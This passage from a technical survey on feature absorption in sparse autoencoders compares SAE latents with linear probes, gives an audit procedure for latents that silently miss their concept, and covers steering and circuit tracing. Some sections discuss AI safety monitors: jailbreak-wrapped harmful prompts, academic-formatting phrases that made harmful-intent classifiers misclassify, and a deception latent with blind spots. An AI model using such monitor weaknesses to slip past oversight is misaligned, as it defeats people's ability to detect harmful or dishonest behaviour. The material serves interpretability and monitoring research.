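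Two findings suggest that absorption isn't the main reason these classifiers perform worse. Absorption increases with SAE width, but width made little difference to the classifiers' scores. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka SAEs. These designs differ a lot in how much they absorb, yet the newer ones scored only slightly better, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

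Neither sign is conclusive. Many of the 113 tasks don't involve an obvious hierarchy, and 128 latents may be too few to undo absorption where it occurs. The average activation of a latent that fires only on "short" differs little between positive and negative examples, so the selection step would probably leave it out. If thousands of such latents each absorb one word, a classifier on 128 latents leaves out most of them.

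One failure looks a lot like absorption. Latent 122774 detects the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the text into French. It doesn't fire on the French phrase. This would be absorption if a latent for French household words carries a shared "living room" concept, but latent 122774 may only ever have represented the English phrase. Telling these explanations apart would require checking which latents fire on the French phrase and whether they write the same direction.

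### Lost information and divided information

Absorption moves a concept from one latent to another but leaves it in the reconstruction. A probe trained on the reconstruction can therefore distinguish absorption from information loss.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared latents with probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's refusals. To make the test harder, they also wrapped harmful text in harmless requests, such as asking how many words it contains. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from different datasets with different jailbreaks.

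A linear probe on the activations had an AUROC above 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. No single latent could fit the training data. A classifier on about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on similar examples, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of this gap.

Probes on the reconstruction show where the problem lies:

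| SAE | AUROC lost on similar examples | AUROC lost on new jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.002 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chat data | 0.002 | 0.039 |

On similar examples, the SAE's reconstruction keeps almost all the information the probe needs, so lost information can't explain why single latents do so badly. On new jailbreaks, the SAE does lose relevant information, and absorption doesn't explain that part of the gap between single latents and the probe.

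The rest comes from how the SAE divides information among its latents, which could involve absorption. For example, a general "harmful request" latent might not fire on prompts where a latent for explosives does. But Smith and colleagues didn't look for specific latents that take over from a general one. They give several other explanations, including that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and that latents may represent misleading patterns in the training data just as well as the real signal. They suspect a mixture of causes.

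*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a biology model, where the concepts are parts of a protein's shape. For the helix, a probe reached an F1 of 0.85 and the best single latent reached 0.73. For the strand, the scores were 0.82 and 0.51. A probe on all the latents recovered about 97 percent of the original probe's F1 in the model's trunk, but only about 82 percent in its later diffusion stage. In the trunk, the SAE therefore keeps nearly all of the information, but no single latent captures all of it. Either absorption or ordinary splitting would produce this result, so the comparison can't distinguish them.

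### Do latents fire on new examples of their own kind?

All these comparisons start from a concept that a person has chosen. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, start from the latent instead and measure its sensitivity, meaning how often it fires on new text that resembles the text it already fires on. For each latent, they:

1. collect 15 snippets on which it fires, including the 10 strongest;
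2. ask a language model to write 10 new snippets of the same kind, without giving it a description of the latent; and
3. count the share of new snippets on which the latent fires.

Leaving out the description prevents a wrong one from lowering the score. The new snippets could still be poor imitations, so people rated 62 that had failed to activate a latent, without knowing where the snippets came from. The raters judged 79 percent of them indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83 percent of snippets that did activate the latent.

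Most latents did well in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. But some latents that seemed easy to interpret were unreliable. In one of the million-latent SAEs, 1,347 of the latents tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of their new snippets, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth.

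Sensitivity falls with width and rises with L0, as it would if absorption were responsible. Tian and colleagues describe absorption as a special case of poor sensitivity with a known cause, but they don't test whether another latent fires in place of the one that fails to. Their results suggest that poor sensitivity has at least one other cause, because sensitivity fell with width in all seven SAE designs they tested, including Matryoshka SAEs, whose absorption scores barely changed with width.

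A high sensitivity score doesn't rule out absorption either. The language model imitates snippets on which the latent fired, and these can't include the absorbed cases. For a "starts with S" latent, the new snippets might contain "sand" or "seven", but rarely "short". The latent could have a hundred such exceptions and still score 1. The averages also leave out rare latents and those that need a longer context to fire. These made up 79 percent of the latents sampled from the widest SAEs, so the method gives little information about most of the dictionary.

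### What latents offer that probes don't

Latents can suggest concepts that nobody was looking for, while a probe can only detect a concept that someone has already thought of and labeled. For example, the *Boltz-1* paper cites a latent for a motif in kinases, a family of enzymes, that is absent from the annotations in the protein database SwissProt. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) also notes that a probe, unlike an SAE, requires choosing in advance what to predict. Even so, its probe predicts errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single latent passes the study's tests for that task.

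Latents have also helped researchers find mistakes in their data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only their harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have learned to detect punctuation. They fixed the data before training their probes, so the SAE contributed to the probe's near-perfect score. At Anthropic, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found a latent for academic formatting instructions that their classifier associated with harmless prompts. Adding such instructions to 300 harmful prompts made both the classifier on latents and the one on raw activations misclassify them almost every time. Phrases the researchers found by inspecting the raw activations worked far less well.

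Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to find similar problems in datasets. For example, about a quarter of the labels in a widely used grammar dataset appeared to be wrong. However, they could find the same problems with ordinary probes by looking at the text on which a probe scored highest. SAEs are still convenient for this because the latents and their descriptions already exist. Absorption does little harm here because a researcher can learn from a latent even if it doesn't fire every time the concept appears.

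First-letter latents in a sparse dictionary have high precision and low recall. A latent firing is therefore good evidence that its concept is present, but if it doesn't fire, that is much weaker evidence that the concept is absent.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) replies to *AxBench*, arguing that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. It concerns steering (changing a model's behavior by editing its activations), so it doesn't alter the detection results.

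### Detection in 2026

For a known concept with labeled examples, a probe is the better first choice, and it may need very few positive examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam in Gemma 2 9B and dishonest answers in Llama 3.3 70B, using one to ten positive examples and hundreds or thousands of negative ones. For the best probes, using all the negatives instead of only as many as there were positives raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on average. Adding positive examples written by a language model helped as much as doubling the real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the spam probes worse.

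This weakens one argument for latents, that rare behavior provides too few examples to train a probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that spam is a simple concept and that success on it doesn't guarantee success on new and complex kinds of misbehavior. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that both linear probes and SAEs fail on combinations of concepts that were absent from their training data. A probe is therefore a useful reference for judging a latent, but like a latent, it can miss a concept that is present.

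Without labeled data, latents are still a reasonable way to find candidate concepts, which a researcher can then label and train a probe for. Google DeepMind's team lowered the priority of SAE research after its results on harmful intent but kept SAEs as one of its tools. Other groups are still developing SAEs. For example, Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* includes work on "turn-averaged" SAEs.

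A newer option is to translate activations directly into text. Anthropic writes in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that tools such as SAEs have taught it a great deal but "don't speak for themselves". A written account could spare researchers from guessing what a latent means, which was the largest source of error in *AxBench*. But the text could still omit a concept that is present in the activations, just as a latent can fail to fire when its concept is present.

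## Checking a latent for silent false negatives

The usual ways of inspecting a latent don't measure its recall, so anyone who wants to rely on its silences needs a separate test.

### Why dashboards hide the misses

Most people learn what a latent does from its dashboard, a page of text snippets on which it fired. *DECODE* (2026), which studies failures of automatic descriptions, takes 20 such snippets per latent from Neuronpedia, five from each of four bands of activation strength. The sample includes weak firings as well as strong ones, but no snippets on which the latent didn't fire. If every snippet contains a highlighted word that starts with S, the latent's precision is probably high. But the page would look the same whether its recall was 0.99 or 0.2, because it leaves out the snippets where the latent should have fired and didn't.

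Descriptions written from these snippets have the same gap. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that descriptions based on the strongest examples were concise but didn't cover everything the latent responds to, while descriptions based on examples from the full range of activation strengths were too broad. An overly broad description makes readers expect the latent to fire where it doesn't.

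Researchers usually score a description by asking a language model to use it to tell activating text from random text on which the latent was silent. Random text rarely contains a miss. If a concept appears in 1 percent of passages and the latent misses a tenth of those, only about one in 1,000 silent passages is a miss. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* uses 100 non-activating examples per latent, which would include a miss about 10 percent of the time. The version in SAEBench uses 10 random sequences, which would include one about 1 percent of the time. Even when a miss turns up, it counts as one mistake by the description.

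Gao and colleagues give the example of a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" can get a high score, although the unit doesn't fire on any other use of the word. They say the description has poor precision, because the unit fires on only a small share of the uses of "stop". That share is also the unit's recall as a detector of "stop". They left estimating this share for arbitrary English descriptions to future work.

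*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a harder test that adds as many as 50 examples where the latent is silent but another latent with a similar decoder direction fires. These examples should include absorbed cases if the two decoder directions are close, as in the fully absorbed toy code, where their cosine similarity is 0.71. But the "short" latent had a similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, so a search for similar decoder directions could easily miss it.

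### How much recall absorption can cost

Suppose three child latents have fully absorbed a parent concept, and the three children make up 5, 3 and 2 percent of the parent's occurrences. The main latent is silent on all of them, so its recall can't exceed 90 percent, however well it does on everything else. In general, if absorbed child $i$ makes up a share $s_i$ of the parent's occurrences and the children never overlap,

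$$\text{recall} \le 1 - \sum_i s_i$$

Other misses lower recall further. If the latent also misses 5 percent of the remaining cases, its recall is $0.90 \times 0.95$, or 85.5 percent.

A latent's measured recall depends on whether one counts entries in a word list or mentions in text, and on which text one uses. Suppose the parent is "animal", the absorbed children are "dog", "horse" and "fish", and a word list contains 300 animal names. The latent misses 3 of the 300 words, so its recall on the list is at most 99 percent. In running text where those three words make up 10 percent of all mentions of animals, its recall is at most 90 percent. On a forum for dog owners, the same latent might miss most mentions of animals.

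The absorption rate and the absorption score both give every token in the model's vocabulary equal weight, so "short" counts no more than a token that hardly anyone uses. A monitor should be judged by the figure for running text, ideally the kind of text the monitor will process. That figure will often be worse, because common words are more likely to have their own latents and absorbing a common child reduces the sparsity penalty more. It can also be better, when one latent absorbs hundreds of rare tokens.

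### The audit, step by step

The following procedure adapts the first-letter tests of Chanin and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues to a single latent and running text.

1. **Collect positive cases without using the latent.** They can come from a word list, an existing dataset, or a person or language model reading ordinary text. Snippets from the dashboard won't do, because they leave out the misses from the start. If a child makes up 2 percent of occurrences, it takes about 150 positives to have a 95 percent chance of including it even once.
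2. **Train a linear probe, and test it on children it hasn't seen.** A probe trained on "dog" can learn that word as a sign of "animal". The "dog" latent would then seem to carry the animal direction even if the model had no such direction. First-letter tests avoid this because their training and test tokens are different words. In running text, the same word keeps recurring, so the auditor has to hold out whole words. Training several probes, each with different words left out, covers them all.
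3. **List the cases that the probe accepts and the latent misses.** If the probe also rejects a case, either the probe is weak or the activation doesn't contain the concept in a linear form. A better probe or another layer may settle which. Until then, the miss isn't evidence against the SAE.
4. **Run the probe on the SAE's reconstruction.** If it now rejects a case, the SAE has lost the concept on that input, which points to a missing feature and not to absorption.
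5. **See which latents fire on the remaining misses and how much of the probe direction each one writes.** A latent's share is its contribution divided by the model's projection, $z(d \cdot p)/(a \cdot p)$. A large share from one specific latent suggests absorption. Many small shares may be shared absorption or accidental overlap, and repeating the step with random directions shows how much overlap to expect by chance.
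6. **Group the misses by child concept.** Under full absorption, the latent should miss nearly every "dog", not one in ten. Misses spread thinly over many words are more likely to come from noise or a high threshold. If the misses follow a simple rule, such as capital letters, the cause is probably ordinary splitting.
7. **Choose a remedy and test it on new examples.** The options are to add the child latents, lower the threshold or use the probe. The first set of examples would flatter the result, because the auditor used it to choose the remedy.

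Step 5 relies on projections, which disagreed with ablation in kubadvorak's capitalization test. Ablating the suspected latent is therefore a useful extra check if the model can perform a task that depends on the concept.

Lowering the threshold helps only when the main latent still responds to the missed cases. Under partial absorption, it still responds weakly. Under full absorption in the two-feature proof, the main latent's encoder outputs exactly zero for "short", the same as for a word with neither feature, so no threshold can separate the two words.

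### An invented example

An auditor finds 1,000 mentions of animals in running text and checks a latent that appears to stand for "animal". It fires on 850 of them. The other 150 fall into five groups:

| Missed mentions | Number | Probe on the activation | Probe on the reconstruction | Main source of the "animal" direction | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 50 | Accepts | Accepts | "Dog" latent, 80% | Absorption |
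| "horse" | 30 | Accepts | Accepts | "Horse" latent, 70% | Absorption |
| "fish" | 20 | Accepts | Accepts | "Fish" latent, 75% | Absorption |
| Various rare animals | 20 | Accepts | Rejects | None | Missing feature |
| Unusual mentions | 30 | Rejects | Not tested | Not tested | Weak probe, or concept not in the activation |

Absorption accounts for 100 of the 150 misses. Fixing it completely would raise recall from 85 to 95 percent, and no choice of latents is likely to recover the other 50 misses.

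Precision depends on what else the child latents fire on. Suppose the main latent fires on 50 tokens that aren't animals. The "dog" latent adds 5 false alarms, from phrases like "hot dog", and the "horse" latent adds another 5. The "fish" latent adds 40, because it also fires when people fish for compliments. If none of these overlap, and the probe has 40 false alarms of its own, the detectors compare as follows:

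| Detector | Correct firings | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main latent | 850 | 50 | 85.0% | 94.4% | 0.895 |
| Main, "dog" and "horse" | 930 | 60 | 93.0% | 93.9% | 0.935 |
| Main and all three children | 950 | 100 | 95.0% | 90.5% | 0.927 |
| Probe | 970 | 40 | 97.0% | 96.0% | 0.965 |

Adding a child latent never lowers recall, but it raises precision only if its new firings are correct more often than the detector's existing ones. In a strict hierarchy, where the three child latents fire only on animals, precision would rise to 95 percent. Here, only a third of the "fish" latent's firings are correct, so adding it raises recall by two points but lowers precision by more than three. This could still be worthwhile for a monitor where a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

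The probe does best in this example, as probes usually did in the published comparisons, and the auditor has already had to train one. The child latents are more useful when someone needs to see why a detector fired, or when the labels are good enough for finding false negatives but too few to train a probe that stays accurate on new text.

### A latent for deception

Labels are much harder to get for a concept like deception, which has no word list. *Looking for feature absorption automatically* illustrates the worry with a latent that seems to track deceptive behavior but actually tracks "deceptive behavior, except not deception on Monday". Someone using this latent as a monitor would have little reason to check for the Monday exception.

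A researcher can create some positive cases by instructing a model to answer falsely when the true answer is known, so that the setup supplies the labels. A few may be enough for a first audit. Tyagi and Heimersheim, who trained probes for dishonest answers on ten or fewer positive examples, included one kind of probe that has no weights to fit:

$$\text{score}(x) = \cos(x, \bar{a}^+) - \cos(x, \bar{a}^-)$$

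Here $\bar{a}^+$ and $\bar{a}^-$ are the average activations of the positive and negative examples. Each text contributes one vector, which we get by combining its token activations or selecting one of them. The score is high if a new activation points more towards the positive average than the negative one.

A probe like this can miss the same cases as the latent. If all its examples of lies are about money, it might miss a lie about medicine, and the audit would then exclude that lie because the probe didn't flag it. Ten lies about different subjects are a better test than a hundred about the same subject, since absorption follows child concepts.

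Researchers can use other latents to choose subjects for the test texts. *Looking for feature absorption automatically* proposes asking a language model for text that should activate two given latents, then checking whether both fire. For "starts with e" and "related to pachyderms", the model should produce "elephant". The post suggests this as a way to discard false candidates, but the same method could test a deception latent. A researcher could request deceptive messages about taxes, software or Mondays and see where the latent doesn't fire. Unlike the imitated snippets in the test by Tian and colleagues, these requests don't start from cases on which the latent has fired.

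If there are no positive cases, the latent's decoder direction can replace the probe, since in the toy model it still matched the parent feature. One can project every activation onto it and read the inputs where the projection is high but the latent didn't fire. In a language model, overlapping features will produce many false candidates, so this method can find inputs to check but can't estimate recall.

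If a latent has a match in a narrower dictionary, the inputs on which only the match fires are also worth checking for absorption, though the match may simply be less precise. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, about 70 percent of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger dictionaries, which had up to 131,072 latents, but that result comes from embedding models.

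These substitutes can reveal some of the cases that a deception latent misses, but none can show that it has high recall. The latent's failure to fire therefore remains weak evidence that a model is being honest.

### Mismatched encoders and decoders

A mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder may indicate absorption, and checking for it requires no labels. It can also help distinguish absorption from hedging. *Feature Hedging* shows that hedging mixes a second feature into both the encoder and the decoder, while absorption affects the two differently.

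But encoder and decoder directions often differ anyway. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between each latent's encoder and decoder directions. In the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, the average was about 0.8, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B, had values well below those for Gemma. A fully absorbed pair in the toy model has a similarity of 0.71, which would not stand out in either collection. Even without a hierarchy, an encoder direction can differ from its decoder direction because the encoder must avoid responding to other features that overlap with its own.

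Absorption can also leave almost no mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder. The "S" component makes up 1.4 percent of the squared length of the "short" latent's decoder column. If the latent's encoder matched the rest of that column exactly, the cosine similarity between the encoder and the full column would be 0.993.

Zhang and colleagues report a median similarity of 0.94 for the latents they examined in one layer of Pythia-160M and take this as evidence against hedging. But a high similarity can't rule out hedging that affects both directions equally.

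A more specific sign is that the child latent's decoder contains some of the parent latent's direction, but the parent's encoder responds little or not at all to the child's decoder direction. This pattern narrows the search, but ordinary encoders also suppress their responses to similar latents, so a pair that shows it is only a candidate for the audit above.

### Searching for absorbed pairs automatically

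*Looking for feature absorption automatically* tried to find absorbed pairs from their effects on the model. The idea is that the "short" latent and the "starts with S" latent both influence what later layers do with the first letter, but they never fire on the same token. The search used Gemma 2 2B and two Gemma Scope SAEs, the second reading a later layer than the first:

1. Ablate a latent in the first SAE and record how the activation of every latent in the second SAE changes.
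2. Repeat this for other latents, which gives each one a list of effects.
3. Look for pairs with similar lists that never fired on the same token in about a million prompts.

This didn't work in practice. Some pairs had no apparent connection, and others did fire together when the researchers wrote a suitable prompt. The search also returned pairs of single-word latents, as might exist for "Barack" and "Obama", that affect the model similarly but can't fire on the same token. The similarity scores didn't form the two clusters expected if the method separated absorbed pairs from the rest, and plausible cases of absorption appeared at both ends of the range.

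More data might remove some of the coincidences, but the method would still exclude partial absorption, because there the two latents fire together. It would also still fail if the second SAE has absorbed the same pair. Ablating the first SAE's "short" latent would then affect only the second SAE's "short" latent, and the shared effect on first letters would disappear.

Cao and colleagues take a different approach to finding parents and children. For a possible parent latent $p$ and child latent $c$, they compute

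$$S = \min(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p)$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the two decoder directions. The direction $d_c^*$ comes from a probe trained to predict when the child latent fires, so it needs no human labels. A high score means that both decoders point towards the child's concept. This weeds out accidental pairs. For example, a latent for times and dates appeared to be the parent of a latent for words like "Republican" and "Democrat", because it fired weakly on the same tokens, but the score for that pair was low.

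Cao and colleagues also require the parent to fire when the child does, which excludes full absorption. One could instead look for high-scoring pairs that rarely fire together. The choice of $d_c^*$ would matter in this search. A probe that separates "short" from all other tokens may give the "S" direction little weight, because its negatives include other S words. The difference between the average activation on "short" and the average on other tokens would keep more of the "S" direction.

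Chanin and colleagues also suggest using absorption to recover the model's hierarchies, but leave this to future work. If the "short" latent's decoder contains "starts with S", reading decoders could reveal which general concepts each specific concept implies.

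## Effects on ablation, steering and circuit tracing

Researchers also change latent activations to remove a concept from a model, add one, or find out which parts of a computation matter. Where absorption has stopped a latent from activating, switching it off has no effect. Switching off the absorbing latent removes the absorbed concept along with the one in its description.

### Changing one latent at a time

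In the fully absorbed two-feature code, the main latent adds the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction, and the child latent adds both the "short" and "starts with S" directions. Each edit below changes one latent and leaves the other at the value the encoder gave it.

| Edit | Result on "silver" | Result on "short" |
|---|---|---|
| Set the main latent to 0 | "Starts with S" disappears | Nothing changes |
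| Set the child latent to 0 | Nothing changes | "Short" and "starts with S" both disappear |
| Set the main latent to 1 | Nothing changes | "Starts with S" doubles |

Someone who tested the main latent only on "short" could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter. When absorption is partial, the edit has a weaker effect rather than none. In the toy model where the parent's strength varied, switching off the main latent when both features were present would typically remove only about a fifth of the concept.

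Swapping one child concept for another can also go wrong. Suppose the "dog" latent has absorbed "animal" but the "cat" latent hasn't. To turn a dog into a cat, a researcher sets the "dog" latent to zero and the "cat" latent to its usual value. The "animal" latent was inactive on "dog" and stays inactive, so the edited activation represents "cat" without "animal". After the opposite swap, the activation includes "animal" twice, once from the "animal" latent and once from the "dog" latent.

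Steering often multiplies a latent's activation by some factor, which has no effect if the activation is zero. Adding the main latent's decoder direction straight to the model's activation avoids this problem, because the direction is available whether or not the latent fires. To remove a concept, one can subtract everything that lies along its direction $p$, whichever latent wrote it:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot p)\,p$$

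In the toy model, this deletes "starts with S" from both words and leaves "short" unchanged. In a language model, it also deletes a little of every feature that overlaps with $p$. Finding a good $p$ usually requires a probe and labels.

### Editing the first letter

Chanin and colleagues tried to change which first letter Gemma 2 2B reports for a word. For each word, they:

1. picked a new letter at random;
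2. found the latents that best matched the probes for the true letter and the new one;
3. encoded the model's activation with the SAE and set the true letter's latent to zero; and
4. set the new letter's latent to its average activation on words that start with that letter.

Letter-replacement experiments with the Gemma Scope SAEs for layers 0 to 9 measured how far the probability of the true letter fell and how far that of the new letter rose. The best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, substantially replaced the true letter with the new one. Dictionaries with about 16,000 latents worked better than those with 65,000, and an L0 between 75 and 150 worked best. These results are averages, and they varied widely between words. Some edits succeeded completely, while others had no effect. Success also depended on both the original letter and its replacement.

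Absorption would produce this unevenness. On "short", the S latent is already at zero, so step 3 changes nothing. The "short" latent keeps writing "starts with S" while step 4 adds the new letter, so the model receives both letters. However, Chanin and colleagues don't report whether the words on which the edit failed were the ones where the main latent was at zero. Ordinary splitting could also explain some failures, since the edit switches off only one latent per letter and would miss a separate latent for capitals. Sorting the words by whether the main latent fired before the edit, and then by which other latents wrote the letter, would help distinguish the two explanations.

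Chanin and colleagues connect the better edits to the latents' higher F1 scores. However, F1 in the early layers peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 50, well below the best range for editing, so the two match only loosely. Recall probably matters more for editing than F1 does. Every edited word starts with the letter the researchers are trying to remove, so a latent for that letter does no harm by also firing on other words. Latents in SAEs with a higher L0 also miss fewer of the words that start with their letter.

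### Removing a concept with many latents

A researcher can set several latents to zero at once, which helps if the set includes the absorbing ones. Karvonen and colleagues built two of SAEBench's tests on this method. They chose zeroing over steering because steering a few latents hard can change a model's behavior even when many others carry the concept. Zeroing removes the concept completely only if the researcher has found every latent that carries it.

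The spurious correlation removal test starts with a classifier trained on biographies of male professors and female nurses, which learns gender along with profession. The test zeroes the latents most relevant to gender and measures how well the classifier then identifies professions in a balanced set. Targeted probe perturbation zeroes the latents for one class, such as dentists, and checks whether the classifier for dentists gets worse while those for other professions don't. Absorption could lower both scores, because leaving child latents on would preserve some of the unwanted concept, while zeroing them would also remove other concepts they encode.

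For most SAE designs, spurious correlation removal got worse as the dictionary grew from about 16,000 to 65,000 latents. Both tests also got worse with width in the Gemma Scope SAEs. Zeroing 20 latents changes a smaller share of a wider dictionary, but the decline persisted in most designs when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number zeroed from 5 to 500. They suggest feature splitting or absorption may be the cause.

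This is a hypothesis, and they didn't test it by checking which latents still carried the concept. Some of their own results fit it poorly. Standard ReLU SAEs had the worst absorption scores, and these worsened with width, yet their scores for removing spurious correlations improved with width, as did those of Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption falls as L0 rises, and targeted probe perturbation works best at an L0 above 400, which fits the hypothesis, but spurious correlation removal doesn't also work best at high L0. In Chanin's audit, a dictionary of true features did worse on spurious correlation removal than some trained SAEs, so a low score on that test isn't good evidence of a bad dictionary.

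Absorption can also interfere with unlearning. SAEBench's unlearning test is meant to make a model forget dangerous biology by setting selected latents to negative values, but only when they fire. If a general biology latent doesn't fire on a topic because a specific latent has absorbed it, the general latent's value isn't changed on that topic.

### Why a circuit needs more latents

A circuit is a set of connected components that together account for something a model does. If the components are latents, a circuit for naming first letters might contain one "starts with S" latent that feeds three later ones. That latent adds one node and three connections to the circuit. If latents for 20 words have absorbed the letter, covering every word takes 21 nodes and 63 connections instead, and more if the later latents also have exceptions. Chanin and colleagues therefore warn that describing a model's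 behavior may take many more latents than expected.

On a single prompt, absorption makes the circuit smaller, because a word like "short" activates one latent instead of two. But the circuit for "silver" runs through the "starts with S" latent, while the circuit for "short" runs through a latent for that word alone, so the model appears to have two mechanisms when it may have only one.

Circuit tracing that averages effects over prompts can miss absorbing latents, because each one matters on only a few prompts. Suppose a test uses 100 words that start with S. The main latent handles 80 of them, and 20 absorbing latents handle one each. If each latent has an effect of 1 on the words it handles, the average effect is 0.8 for the main latent and 0.01 for each absorbing latent. A researcher who keeps only latents with an average effect above 0.05 gets a circuit with one node, which fails on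 20 of the 100 words.

### Anthropic's circuit tracing and grouping by hand

The best-known circuits of this kind come from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues' *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which used cross-layer transcoders to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model with 18 layers. The original kind of transcoder, from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), takes the input of an MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token position separately) and predicts its output. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

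In circuit tracing, researchers draw an attribution graph for a given prompt. Its nodes include the active latents, and its connections show how much each node contributes to later latents and to the answer. Even after researchers remove the less important parts, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

Ameisen and colleagues list absorption among the limitations of their method. They illustrate it with a latent for U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles, but don't measure how often such latents occur. Their evidence concerns splitting. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a latent that fired on all twelve, as a general "say 'during'" latent should. None did, and latents became less general as the transcoder grew. This could be complete splitting, with no general latent left, or a general latent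 with gaps. Distinguishing the two would require knowing whether some latent fired on most of the prompts and what replaced it on the rest.

Ameisen and colleagues work around this by grouping related latents by hand into "supernodes". For example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three latents fire on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three feed the same later latents, so they treat the three as one. As with the "short" latent, latents for a particular word carry its first letter. Whether this counts as absorption depends on whether the transcoder also has a general "starts with D" latent that didn't fire, which they don't report.

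Grouping also makes interventions more robust. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole supernode at once, for instance by reversing the sign of every activation in it, so an edit can affect several latents that share a concept. In the acronym example, suppressing the "Digital" group also weakened the latents for saying "DA". However, such a test can't show which latents in the group mattered. They add that grouping takes a lot of work and probably loses information. They also note that different members of a group may be active on different prompts, which makes it hard to see how far a mechanism generalizes. They tried automatic clustering, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

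Language models can now do some of this work. In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, a language model groups latents using their written descriptions. On questions about capitals that need an intermediate step, it recovered a group for that step in 97 of 100 prompts, and its groups were as interpretable as those made by people. Absorption would be a harder test because a description of the "short" latent would probably mention the word but not its first letter, so a model given only descriptions would have little basis for grouping it with "starts with S".

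Attribution graphs normally include only active latents, so they leave out a silent main latent. Adding it by hand could be misleading, because its encoder has a negative component along the child's direction and the graph could show "short" inhibiting "starts with S". Ameisen and colleagues found cases where suppression is part of the model's mechanism, such as latents for known entities that suppress "can't answer" latents. But in an absorbed pair, the inhibition may exist only in the dictionary and not in the model.

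### Do transcoders and crosscoders absorb features?

In theory they should, because they are also trained to be sparse. The cross-layer transcoder's penalty for one latent is proportional to

$$\tanh(c\,\|d\|\,z)$$

where $z$ is the latent's activation, $\|d\|$ is the length of everything it writes across layers, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose the MLP outputs contain a parent and a child, orthogonal and each of length 1. Writing them with two latents costs $2\tanh(c)$, while one latent that writes both costs $\tanh(\sqrt{2}\,c)$. The single latent is between 29 and 50 percent cheaper, depending on $c$. The argument for SAEs therefore carries over, as long as the encoder can tell from the MLP's input when the child is present.

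Direct evidence is thin. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied transcoder latents that closely match a single neuron in the model. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, such a latent typically fired about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same contexts. They note that one could see this as absorption, with other latents taking over the remaining contexts. But a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One of theirs responded to both "red" and "transparent", and a latent that fires only on "red" is arguably an improvement. (They also report a score called "absorption", which measures how often a neuron is active when its latent fires and is a different quantity.)

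Crosscoders use one set of latents to reconstruct activations from several layers or models, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes them as a generalization of SAEs. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), their usual training objective includes a sparsity penalty, so it creates the same incentive for absorption. Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders do remove the repetition of one concept across layers. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer version reduced to latents in layer 1. But merging copies across layers doesn't combine "short", "silver" and the other latents that represent the letter S on different words.

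Sparsity causes at least one related error in crosscoders, which researchers use to compare a base model with its chat-trained version. A latent that writes only to the chat model looks like something chat training added. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that most such latents in a crosscoder trained with an L1 penalty were suspect, and relatively few were interpretable. It proposed BatchTopK as an alternative. As with absorption, an inactive or missing latent suggests something false about the model, but the study doesn't show that absorption is the cause.

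None of these studies measured an absorption rate for a transcoder or crosscoder. The first-letter test could be adapted for transcoders by training the probe on the MLP's output, since a transcoder's latents write to that output.

In a review of circuit tracing on Neuronpedia, researchers from five organizations report that they got the best graphs in tests on GPT-2 by training transcoders with an L0 about 5 to 10 times higher than they ultimately wanted and then pruning the graph. They wanted to capture more of the model's computation and didn't test for absorption. But pruning happens after the latents have formed, so it doesn't encourage them to absorb one another, whereas a stronger sparsity penalty during training does.

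## Matryoshka training and its cost

In an ordinary SAE, a parent latent can stay inactive without increasing the loss as long as another latent supplies its direction. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues named after Russian nesting dolls, penalize this inactivity by making parts of the dictionary reconstruct the input on their own. This greatly reduces absorption in most tests but also makes feature hedging more likely.

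### Nested dictionaries

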